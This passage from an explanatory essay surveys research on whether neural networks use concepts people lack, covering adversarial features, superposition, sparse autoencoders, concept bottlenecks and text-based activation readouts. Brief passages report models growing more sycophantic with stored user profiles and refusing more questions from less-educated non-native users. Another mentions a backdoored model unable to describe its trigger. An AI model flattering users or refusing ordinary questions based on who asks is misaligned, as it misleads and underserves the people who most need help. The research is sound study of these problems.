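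Personalization can also worsen language models' tendency to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. In 2025, Shomik Jain and colleagues gave models two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and found that the models generally became more agreeable when they had information about the user. The increase was largest when that information was a stored profile. If a chatbot has stored that the heart patient is proud of his cycling, it may be more likely to accept his mistaken theory that his heart rate stayed low because he is so fit.

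Finally, people who need the most help may get the worst answers. In 2024, Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara gave three language models multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, each with a short invented biography of the person asking. The models were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or poor English, and least accurate when it described someone with both. One of them, Claude 3 Opus, refused to answer about 11% of the questions from less educated users who were not native English speakers, compared with under 4% of questions without a biography.

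Simpler wording can't explain this, because the correct option was the same for everyone. The users were invented and the models are several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. But a participant in the TalkTuner study had a similar problem. A system that assumes a patient is uneducated might leave his chest pain out of an explanation along with the jargon.

Developers can test for this before they release a system. They can run the same case through it with different user profiles, list the facts in each explanation, and check that every version contains the ones that matter for the decision.

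## Why neural networks learn concepts that people lack

If a network relied on a concept that people lack, even a well-tailored explanation will leave that concept out. Networks learn such concepts for several reasons, and some of these concepts are much easier to explain than others.

### Concepts that nobody has to talk about

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. The set of human concepts therefore keeps changing. A hundred years ago, "smartphone" was not one of them, and hunters 100,000 years ago probably had many concepts that we no longer understand.

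People need shared concepts to communicate, and they use the same concepts for many tasks. A cardiologist uses "poor exercise tolerance" to make a diagnosis, write a referral and advise a patient about sport. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, point out that training does not require a network to communicate effectively, and that a simple classification task can often be solved with shortcuts. The heart network only has to estimate risk, so if an odd combination of age, cholesterol and heart rate made its estimates more accurate, training would strengthen that combination even if it was useless in conversation.

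Freiesleben gives the example of a network that distinguishes sweaters from shoes. It could use their shape, which defines them, or shoelaces, a clue that people use too. It could also use a texture typical of sweaters, which people ignore, or a background that happens to be common in one set of photos. Training rewards the use of any feature that predicts the right label. Freiesleben suspects that people have only ever used a small fraction of the useful concepts that exist.

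This argument is weaker for large language models, which perform many tasks and learn from text that people wrote to communicate. Freiesleben, who focuses on classifiers, thinks models that generate text or images are more likely to represent concepts, because generation requires a richer set of them. Still, training does not require a language model's internal steps to match the ones people describe. For example, Claude was trained on many explanations of how to carry the 1, but it uses a different method to add 36 and 59.

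### Patterns that people don't notice

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. In 2014, researchers added faint noise to a photo of a panda, and a network labelled the altered photo a gibbon. The two photos look identical to people.

Many researchers took such mistakes for glitches. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the alterations often change patterns that really do help to predict the label. They call any number computed from an input $x$ a feature, $f(x)$. If the label $y$ is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, a feature is useful when

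$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ \ge\ \rho\ >\ 0$$

and robust when it stays useful after the most damaging small change $\delta$ that an attacker is allowed to make:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Bigl[\,\inf_{\delta}\; y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Bigr]\ \ge\ \gamma\ >\ 0$$

Suppose a feature that measures ear shape has an average usefulness of 0.8, and an invisible change to the picture can lower it by at most 0.1. The feature is robust because its usefulness stays at 0.7 or above. A feature that measures fine texture might have a usefulness of 0.3, which an invisible change can lower by 0.5. Its usefulness is then −0.2, so the texture now suggests the wrong animal. In ordinary training, the network learns to use both features because nobody alters the training pictures.

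To test whether networks can learn from non-robust features alone, Ilyas and colleagues carried out this experiment:

1. They trained a network in the usual way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, such as dogs, frogs and ships.
2. They picked a new class for each training photo at random. A photo of a dog might get "ship".
3. They altered the photo very slightly, until the network classified it as a ship, and labelled it "ship". To a person, it was still obviously a dog.
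4. They trained a new network from scratch on these photos and labels.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary photos with correct labels.

In a second version, the new class depended on the old one, so that every dog might be labeled a frog. A network that learned to recognize dogs by their shape would then mislabel every dog in the final test as a frog. The researchers also repeated both versions with a simplified form of ImageNet, a larger photo collection.

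| Training photos | Correct on ordinary CIFAR-10 photos | Correct on ordinary ImageNet photos |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new networks classified far more CIFAR-10 photos correctly than the 10% expected from guessing, although the labels they learned from looked wrong to people. Eric Wallace objected that the new networks had learned indirectly from the first one, which had seen correct labels. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this, but replied that the knowledge could only have passed through the non-robust features. The second version of the experiment supports their reply, because relying on visible shapes in that version would have led the network to wrong answers.

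### Knowledge or artefact?

The experiment shows that these patterns are useful for prediction, but it is less clear whether we can learn anything about dogs and ships from them. In 2020, the philosopher Cameron Buckner suggested that some might be artefacts, meaning systematic patterns that arise when an instrument interacts with the world. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn doesn't change. This Doppler effect misleads people who don't know about it, but once understood, it can be used to measure speed, as weather radar does.

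But Buckner also warned against dismissing whatever people can't perceive. Many birds have four types of colour receptor where most people have three, so they can see real differences in plumage that we miss. He proposed analysing the same data with many different methods to tell real patterns from artefacts, since a pattern that appears repeatedly across methods is less likely to be a product of any one method.

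In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether features stay useful across different training methods. They extracted non-robust features from an ordinary classifier and robust ones from a classifier trained to resist attacks, then used each set to train networks in four ways. One method used labels, and the other three used tasks without labels, such as filling in missing parts of a picture. The researchers compared each network's accuracy with that of a network trained the same way on ordinary photos. With the least favourable method for each, robust features gave 79% of the normal accuracy on CIFAR-10 and non-robust features gave 31%. On a set of photos with 200 classes, the figures were 67% and 13%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are mostly shortcuts that suit one way of training.

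In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) replicated the 2019 experiment but found that it doesn't explain all adversarial examples. They trained several networks of the same design from different random starting points. Some altered photos fooled all of the networks, which suggests that the networks shared a feature. Others fooled only the network under attack, a weakness the researchers call a "bug". When they cropped, flipped or slightly rotated the photos, ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label 95% of the time, but 86% of those built to fool a single network went back to the correct label.

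*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognize, such as a cat's whiskers. If so, the network would be using familiar concepts in a fragile way, rather than concepts that people lack.

A hospital could apply Buckner's advice to the heart network. If networks of several designs, trained by different methods on patients from different hospitals, all relied on the same odd combination of measurements, cardiologists would have good reason to study it. If only one did, they should suspect an artefact or a bug.

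### Why one neuron can have several meanings

A neuron is a unit in a network that computes one activation. If each neuron stood for one concept, a layer with 768 neurons could represent only 768 concepts. Many networks appear to represent more concepts than they have neurons by using overlapping directions. Researchers call this superposition.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, illustrate this with three concepts and two neurons. Each concept is an arrow of length 1 on a flat sheet, with 120 degrees between any two arrows. The coordinates of an arrow are the activations it produces in the two neurons:

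| Concept | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The dot product of any two arrows is −0.5. For A and B, it is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87. Suppose an input contains only concept A, so the activations are (1, 0). To find out which concepts are present, the next layer can take the dot product of these activations with each arrow, which gives 1 for A, −0.5 for B and −0.5 for C. Networks commonly replace negative numbers with zero, which leaves 1, 0 and 0, correctly showing that only A is present.

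The method gives wrong results when concepts occur together. With A and B both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the results for A, B and C are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The network identifies the right two concepts but at half their strength. With all three present, the arrows cancel out, so the activations are the same as when none is present. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together, such as "written in French", "mentions a dog" and "is a tax form". Larger layers have room for many more concepts because arrows chosen at random hardly interfere with each other. In 768 dimensions, two such arrows typically have a dot product within about 0.04 of zero.

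This is why a single neuron can be confusing to look at. The three concepts are ordinary, but none of them has its own neuron. Someone who studied only the first neuron in the table would see its activation rise for French and fall for dogs and tax forms.

A network can have mixed neurons without using superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that the arrows for two concepts could be at right angles, with no overlap, and each concept would still affect both neurons if the arrows were turned by 45 degrees. Nobody has measured how much superposition and rotation each contribute to mixed neurons in real networks. Researchers can also overinterpret a neuron. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which the inputs that scored highest along random directions seemed to share a theme about as often as those that most activated real neurons.

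Superposition might also explain some strange patterns in adversarial examples. Suppose 100 unrelated concepts each overlap with "gibbon" by 0.04, and an attacker raises each of them by 0.1. Each change has little effect alone, but together they add 0.4 to "gibbon". Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that small artificial networks became easier to attack as superposition increased, apart from one dip. Training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, they measured superposition only indirectly, and Shi and colleagues describe a study that used a different measure and sometimes found the opposite. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary.

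If Gorton and Lewis are right, the apparent non-human concept in the panda photo may be many familiar concepts interfering with each other.

### Concepts shaped like circles

An arrow suits a concept that can be stronger or weaker, such as how angry a text is, but not the days of the week, because a straight line from Monday to Sunday puts two neighbouring days at opposite ends. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that some language models arrange the days of the week, and the months of the year, in a circle.

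The best-known example of a circular concept comes from a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues examined in 2023. It had learned modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero when they reach a limit, in this case 113. Clocks work the same way, since five hours after 9 o'clock it is 2 o'clock. The network's activations looked like a jumble until the researchers used Fourier analysis, which splits a pattern into regular waves. They found that the network turned each number into an angle and added numbers by adding their angles.

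The same method works on a clock face, where each hour is 30 degrees. The 9 becomes 270 degrees and the 5 becomes 150. Their sum is 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. To choose its answer, the network gives every candidate $c$ a score that is highest when $c$ matches the total angle:

$$\text{score}(c)=\cos\bigl(30^\circ\times(9+5-c)\bigr)$$

For $c=2$, the angle is a full turn and the score is 1. The score is 0.87 for $c=3$ and −1 for $c=8$. With 113 numbers on a single circle, the right answer would score less than 0.002 higher than its neighbours. The network therefore used five circles, on which the numbers advance by different angles, and added up the scores. Only the right answer gets the full score on all five. When the researchers removed these five circles from the calculation, the network failed, while removing others did no harm.

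Children don't learn to add this way, and nobody programmed the network to do it. The method was hard for the researchers to find, but anyone who remembers some trigonometry can follow it.

Methods that look for a single direction can miss or distort such concepts. One such method adds a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to a model's activations to make it, say, more agreeable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested steering on 36 sets of questions about a chatbot's behaviour and personality. The results suggest that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

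### Learning without human examples

A network that never sees human examples is even less likely to learn human concepts. In 2017, DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go purely by playing against itself. It won 100 games to 0 against the AlphaGo version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard sequences of moves that Go players had worked out over centuries, but it later came to prefer some variations that players had not known. It also mastered ladders, zigzag chases that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although beginners are usually taught them early.

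The rules and the aim of winning were the same for the program as for people, which probably explains why so many of the same ideas emerged, as they did in AlphaZero's chess. But people can examine only a few lines of play, and they prefer principles they can remember and teach. A program that plays millions of games against itself has no such limits, so it can use exceptions too numerous for any textbook.

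### Do people and networks group things alike?

To compare human and machine concepts, researchers often show people three pictures and ask which is the odd one out. For a network, they calculate how similar its activations are for each pair of pictures, and take the picture outside the most similar pair as the odd one out.

If asked which of a lemon, a banana and a tennis ball is the odd one out, most people would probably pick the tennis ball, because the others are fruit. A network that mainly registered colour and shape might group the lemon with the ball and pick the banana.

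*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) broke down the choices of people and image networks into the dimensions that best accounted for them. People relied mostly on meaning, such as whether something is an animal, while networks relied much more on appearance. Many of the networks' dimensions were easy to interpret, but they only roughly matched the human ones.

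Making neural networks larger may not close the gap between their concepts and people's. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, found that a network's size and design had almost no effect on how well it matched human judgments, while the training data and the training goal mattered much more. Networks represented food and animals well but did worse on royal and sports-related objects.

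Encouragingly, the same study found that a linear transformation learned from human judgments on one dataset brought the networks' similarity scores substantially closer to people's on two other datasets. A linear transformation stretches and rotates the activations without adding any information, so the networks must already have held much of the information that people use but given it too little weight.

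Later work used this idea to change the networks themselves. People organize what they know at several levels, so that a Labrador is a dog, an animal and a living thing. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) reports that image networks don't capture all these levels accurately. The researchers trained one model to imitate human judgments, then used it to reorganize other networks. The reorganized networks matched people's choices more closely at several levels of abstraction and performed better on various practical tasks. This suggests that human categories are useful to networks too, although ordinary training doesn't fully produce them.

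Language models differ from people in another way, in how they balance storing little against keeping what matters. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) illustrates this trade-off with people who hear that a large brown Labrador was barking loudly near the playground and may remember only "big scary dog near kids". It found that language models form broad categories much like ours but are worse at capturing finer distinctions, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. By a statistical measure, the models compress information more efficiently than people do. Human categories may be less efficient by that measure because people also need them for reasoning and conversation, which would fit Freiesleben's argument.

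These studies measure how people and networks sort things, and two systems can sort differently while using the same concepts. A network that groups the lemon with the tennis ball may well represent "fruit" and just give more weight to "yellow". Low agreement between people and networks is therefore weak evidence that the networks have concepts people lack.

### Human concepts that nobody taught

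Networks also learn many concepts that people recognize, even when nobody has labelled them. The early layers of image networks detect edges, much as filters designed by engineers do. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) traced how a network whose training labels named only the species identified a woodpecker called the northern flicker. They found groups of neurons that seemed to respond to dots, a red spot and black eyes, and the dots contributed most to the identification.

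Engineers can also adapt a network trained on everyday photos to a new task using little data. Freiesleben notes that this would hardly work if the network had learned only quirks of its original photos. This shows that the network's concepts are general, but people may not share them.

Freiesleben is more sceptical of attempts to match single units with concepts. In 2017, David Bau and colleagues compared the parts of a picture that activated a unit with the parts that people had labelled with a concept. Even in the best examples they showed, the two areas overlapped by only about 30%, and 4% was enough to count as a match. One network had up to 37 units for "airplane". In a follow-up study, removing units reduced accuracy on the affected class by an average of only about 8%.

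These figures are good evidence against the idea that each concept has its own unit. They are weaker evidence about whether the network has the concept at all, because superposition would also spread "airplane" over many units. A bigger problem is that people choose the labels. Achtibat and colleagues named the woodpecker's features "based on our subjective understanding" of example pictures. Someone who sees twelve pictures of red patches will think of "red spot" and may not notice a texture that the pictures also share.

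### Unfamiliar, hard to find or impossible to grasp

When researchers can't explain part of a network, there is usually a simpler reason than that it uses concepts humans could never understand. The concept may be unfamiliar because nobody has needed or named it before. For example, adding numbers by turning them into angles was unfamiliar to most people, but it can be explained in a few paragraphs.

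Other concepts are familiar to people but hard to find in a network. For example, superposition can scatter the concept "written in French" across hundreds of neurons. Better tools can solve this problem without anyone having to learn a new concept.

A concept is impossible to grasp only if no amount of teaching would enable people to use it. This is very difficult to establish, because people may later come to understand a concept that nobody understands now. Before the Fourier analysis, for example, the modular addition network might have seemed to use a concept that people couldn't grasp. Freiesleben considers it an open question whether people could understand the non-human concepts in image networks. The best candidates for concepts that people can't grasp are probably patterns that depend on thousands of small details at once, since people can't keep that many in mind.

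Some evidence suggests that the gap between human and machine concepts is smaller than it looks. In 2019, Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone showed people several kinds of adversarial pictures and asked which label a machine would give them. People chose the machine's label more often than chance, so they could partly anticipate mistakes that they would not make themselves.

People can also use a distinction they can't perceive. A birdwatcher will never see the ultraviolet patches on a bird's feathers as another bird does, but with a suitable camera she can find out which birds have them and test whether those birds attract more mates.

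## How much of a network's processing can be put into words

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts a large network uses, so nobody can count how many of them people could understand. Researchers do have tools that translate some of a network's activations into words, but each tool leaves something untranslated. Much of what is left has more ordinary explanations than concepts that humans lack.

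### Splitting activations into components

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of another network. Its first half turns a list of activations $x$ into a much longer list of components $f$, and its second half uses them to rebuild the activations as $\hat x$. Training makes this total as small as possible:

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

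The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty for using components, which can't be negative, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Some versions have no penalty and instead limit how many components can be active at once.

Each active component contributes an arrow, so the tool can often separate concepts that a network stores in superposition. In the earlier example with three concepts and two neurons, concepts A and B together produced the activations (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder with a component for each concept could rebuild these exactly, with A and B each at strength 1. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.2. A single component pointing at (0.5, 0.87) could also rebuild them, with half the penalty. If A and B often occurred together, training might therefore create a component for the pair, even if the network doesn't treat the pair as one concept.

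Components have no names, so language models usually label them. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used three language models to get three descriptions of each of 16,384 components of Gemma-2-9b, an open model from Google. They scored each description in three ways. Two scores measure whether a language model can use the description to tell which texts, or which individual words, activate the component. The third compares the meaning of the description with that of the texts.

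A low score can mean that the component responds to unrelated texts, or that two components divide a concept arbitrarily. But it can also mean that the description missed a pattern, such as a shared word ending. The program DECODE helps people tell these cases apart.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested how interpretable a network's components are without using descriptions of them. They looked at five snippets of text, four of which activated a component, and tried to pick the one that did not. For 56 components of a small language model, they were right 65% of the time on average, compared with 20% by chance. They scored above 80% on a third of the components and below 30% on one in seven.

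### A protein model with few readable components

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports much less success with Boltz-1, an open model that predicts the shapes of proteins. The snippets were short stretches of the amino acid chains that make up proteins. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked for the intruder, and a component passed if Claude was right at least half the time. Only 17 of 141 components (12%) passed.

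People may still be able to understand the other 88%. Claude seems to have mostly compared the highlighted amino acids and made little use of their surroundings. A simple rule that used only those amino acids was right slightly more often than Claude, and 16 of the 17 components that passed with Claude would also have passed with the rule. A component that responds to an amino acid's role in the protein could easily fail such a test. One component failed with a score of 42%, although it responded disproportionately to places where proteins bind zinc, a pattern biologists know well.

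The result also depended on the set-up. Claude got only 17% of some easy control questions right when the researchers limited its replies to 16 tokens, but 97% when they allowed 512. The 141 components all came from one layer, and the researchers chose them from a range of rarely active components after an earlier sample had produced nothing. The 12% is therefore a poor estimate for Boltz-1 as a whole, let alone for other models.

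A component that passes can still get a wrong description. The descriptions of the 17 components named the right amino acids, but only 11 of the 16 testable claims about context held up. One of the claims that held up was about a component that found nine of the 23 examples of a motif typical of kinases, a family of enzymes. Jedryszek and Crook point out that this shows an association, not that Boltz-1 uses the component to predict shapes.

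### Components that are almost always on

Some components are active on 10% to 50% of all tokens, even though the autoencoder is designed to keep most of them off. Researchers suspected that these dense components were by-products of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They removed the part of the activations that the dense components rebuild, trained a new autoencoder on the rest, and found almost no dense components. When they instead removed the part that an equal number of ordinary components rebuild, dense components appeared again, so these components reflect something in the model.

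Many of them have functions that are easy to describe but don't correspond to topics. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, some favour words that begin with a certain letter, and some affect how certain the model's prediction of the next word is.

Other components seem to change their meaning from one text to the next. One pair of opposite components appeared to track "casino facts" and "looking for a buyer" in one text, and healthcare and a press conference in another. The researchers pushed the model towards one or the other component of such pairs and had a language model judge which component's examples the continuation resembled. The answer was unclear for at most about 5% of continuations when the examples came from the same text, but for 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. These components may work like the words "he" and "she", which refer to different people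 in different stories. A fixed topic would not work as a label for such a component, but one sentence is enough to explain what it might do.

Autoencoders also fail to rebuild part of the activations. In 2024, OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million components on GPT-4's activations. When the rebuilt activations replaced the originals, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. The missing part could contain concepts that humans lack, but it could also contain familiar ones.

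### Forcing a network to use named concepts

Engineers can also build a network that has to use named concepts, instead of translating a finished one. In a concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, the first part of the network scores a list of concepts and the second part receives only those scores. A bottleneck version of the heart network might score "poor exercise tolerance", "high cholesterol" and "abnormal heart trace", then estimate the risk from these three scores. If its estimates were as accurate as the original network's, the three concepts would seem to be all that is needed to estimate the risk.

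However, the scores can carry extra information, a problem called leakage. Suppose the network gives patients with poor exercise tolerance a score of 0.80 if they are over 60 and 0.81 if they are younger. A cardiologist would read both as "probably yes", but the second part of the network could use the last digit as a signal of age group. If age helps to predict heart disease, training the two parts together rewards this encoding.

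In 2021, Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. Their model had only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and had to tell odd from even in pictures of digits other than 4 and 5. It did much better than chance, even though its scores for the two concepts should have been useless for this task.

Rounding each score to yes or no limits how much information can leak, since three such answers allow only eight combinations. It may also make the model less accurate, but that wouldn't show that the original network relied on concepts that humans lack, because the list may have left out a familiar one, such as age.

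Paulo and Belrose ran a similar test on a finished model, replacing the real values of its components with values that a language model had predicted from their descriptions. If the descriptions had captured everything important, the model would have worked nearly as well as before. They report that it mostly did not. This is strong evidence that current descriptions are incomplete, but many small errors in ordinary descriptions could add up to the same result.

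### From activations to text and back

A natural language autoencoder, the tool that detected Claude's guesses about users' native languages, describes activations in text instead of using a fixed list of components. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build it from two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a list of activations $h$ and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an estimate $\hat h$ of the activations. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make the squared error $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$ small.

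The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activations, $\bar h$:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Guessing the average scores 0, and perfect recovery scores 1. Both copies first learned from summaries of texts, which typically brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

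The missing 20% to 40% doesn't measure how many concepts humans lack, because putting exact numbers into words can lose variance without losing a concept. For example, a description might turn 0.7134 into "fairly strong". The score also rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so longer training would probably recover more.

A large share of variance isn't necessarily important. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 recovered less variance than those for two smaller Claude models, but its descriptions did best on four of five tests of how informative they were. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

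The score can also make descriptions look better than they are, because the reconstructor is a copy of the model's early and middle layers and can redo some of the model's processing. Suppose certain contracts activate a concept in the model that nobody understands. The reconstructor might produce the right activations from the description "a contract with a late-payment clause", even though that description explains nothing about the concept.

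The two copies might also develop a private code that looks like ordinary English. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor relies mostly on what the descriptions mean.

The descriptions are often wrong about details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training, even as the reconstruction improved.

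But the descriptions do capture information that affects what the model writes. Claude Opus 4.6 had to add a rhyming line to "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to work out how the activations should change. When they made that change in the model, it switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

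Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may hold information it can't express. For example, a model with a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger) may be unable to describe the trigger, even though other tools can detect it.

### Words the model is ready to say

In July 2026, Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It finds words that a model is ready to use, even if it never writes them. The method measures how a tiny change in the activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ would affect the final layer, both at the same token $t$ and at later tokens $t'$. It then averages these effects over a thousand texts:

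$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average shows what a pattern tends to make the model say in general, rather than in one particular text. Multiplying the activations by $J_\ell$ and then by the model's table of output words gives every word in its vocabulary a score.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" scores highly in the middle layers, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps worked 70% of the time across 50 questions of this kind.

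The researchers use the term "J-space" for the patterns they can build from a few of these word directions. Typically, about 25 word directions are active at once, and together they never explain more than 10% of the variance in the activations. Even in the pattern for a single concept, such as a sport or a country, the J-space part accounts for a median of only 6% to 7% of the variance.

That small part, the J-space part, strongly affects what the model can report. The researchers asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it, then tried to make it name a different one by swapping part of the pattern. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% for swapping the rest of the pattern, which holds about 93% of the variance.

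Other tasks hardly depend on the J-space. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" while it read the question:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
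| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a version with a French sentence added switches languages | Yes | Yes |

They also suppressed the ten most active word directions at each token, apart from words the model was about to output. Sonnet 4.5 still answered multiple-choice questions, judged the mood of a text and found answers in a passage about as well as before. But its accuracy on questions like the one about the spider fell to almost zero, and its translations and summaries became worse than those of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. It solved maths problems much better when it could write out the steps.

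The other 90% or more of the variance may still reflect concepts that humans have. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in its J-space. When it was asked how long a line was, numbers appeared there and it answered 46. It had used a familiar concept, line length, without being ready to put it into words. Many of the components outside the J-space track grammar and similar details.

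The lens would also be bad at finding a concept that humans lack, because it has directions only for single tokens in the model's vocabulary. A concept without a word could at best appear as a group of words. After eight animals in a list, for example, the lens showed the names of many animals, including some that weren't on the list. Readers can recognize this group because they know what an animal is, but a group that reflected an unfamiliar concept might look random to them.

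### The case for few alien concepts

None of these tools can settle whether important alien concepts exist. The strong version of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture is that people can understand everything important to a network's behaviour, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as notebooks and computers. The weak version is that they can understand most of it.

The conjecture resembles an argument by the physicist David Deutsch. Any general-purpose computer can run any other computer's programs if it has enough time and memory. Perhaps people are similarly general and can understand any explanation that another intelligence can.

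A person could in principle carry out every multiplication in BERT by hand and still not understand why it classified a comment as toxic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that understanding requires compression, meaning that an explanation must be shorter than what it explains. A network that does well on new cases must have learned regularities, and regularities can be compressed, so there is some reason for optimism about finding a shorter explanation. However, even the shortest accurate explanation might contain a million exceptions.

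The weak version also needs a definition of "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention the share of variance explained as one possibility. This looks like a poor choice given the Jacobian lens results, where a small share of the variance had most of the effect on what the model reported. A better measure would be how much of the network's behaviour on new cases people can predict from the explanations.

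### More distinctions than descriptions

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) considers the opposite case, in which a model uses distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. It calls these xeno-representations. The category is broader than alien concepts because it includes distinctions that people might learn later.

Part of their case is mathematical. Any way of dividing a network's possible states into two groups is a possible distinction. In the usual mathematical idealization, a network has infinitely many possible states, and there are more ways to divide them than there are finite descriptions, so some distinctions have no finite description.

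Real networks have finitely many states, but the number of ways to group those states is still enormous. Ten neurons that are each either on or off have 1,024 possible states, and there are $2^{1024}$, or about $10^{308}$, ways to pick out a set of them. With 26 letters and a space, there are only about $10^{143}$ different texts of 100 characters, so almost none of these sets could have its own description that short.

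This argument doesn't show that any network uses a distinction that people can't describe. It also applies to a thermostat. There are infinitely many ways to divide temperatures into two groups, but a thermostat set to 20 degrees uses only one, which is easy to describe. Most of the possible distinctions in a network are also irrelevant to what it does.

Every distinction that a trained network computes has a finite description, because the network's program and parameters fit in a file. The infinite version of the argument is therefore about distinctions that no real network could compute. Some of the distinctions that networks do use may still have no description short enough for people to understand. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show which distinctions a model uses.

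Probes and TCAV test only for concepts that someone already has in mind, and researchers often judge sparse autoencoders by whether people can name the components. These methods would mostly find familiar concepts even if unfamiliar ones were common.

Pierucci and colleagues suggest first looking for patterns that recur reliably and have a specific effect when researchers change them, and only then trying to interpret them. If every interpretation fails while the effect remains stable, the pattern is a candidate for a concept that humans lack. For example, they imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music and a late branch in a computer program. "Expectation violation" describes this feature roughly, but the model might be using something more precise. A real example would challenge Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture only if the feature mattered to the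 model's behaviour and people still couldn't grasp it after serious attempts to explain it.

### Do models converge on the same concepts?

If different models all represented the world in the same way, people might hope to share that representation. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis: as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared image models with language models by checking whether the same items were close neighbours in both. The representations of better language models matched those of image models more closely, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1.

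In 2026, Fabian Gröger and colleagues challenged the strongest form of this claim. According to Pierucci and colleagues, Gröger's team adjusted the similarity measures for model size and found much weaker evidence of overall convergence. The models still matched on close neighbours, much as two maps can show the same towns next to each other but differ on the shape of the country.

Even complete convergence wouldn't show that people can understand what the models share. Two infrared cameras may produce the same image of a scene that looks dark to us. Neural networks also share some of the non-robust features behind adversarial examples, and people don't normally notice these features. Language models may share familiar concepts partly because they learned from much of the same human writing.

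Convergence is better evidence that a pattern is not an accident of one training run. The Boltz-1 study compared, on a small scale, autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points. Components that recurred across the autoencoders passed the intruder test 53% of the time, compared with 6.5% for the rest. But the components for zinc binding and the kinase motif did not recur reliably, although biologists have understood both patterns for years.

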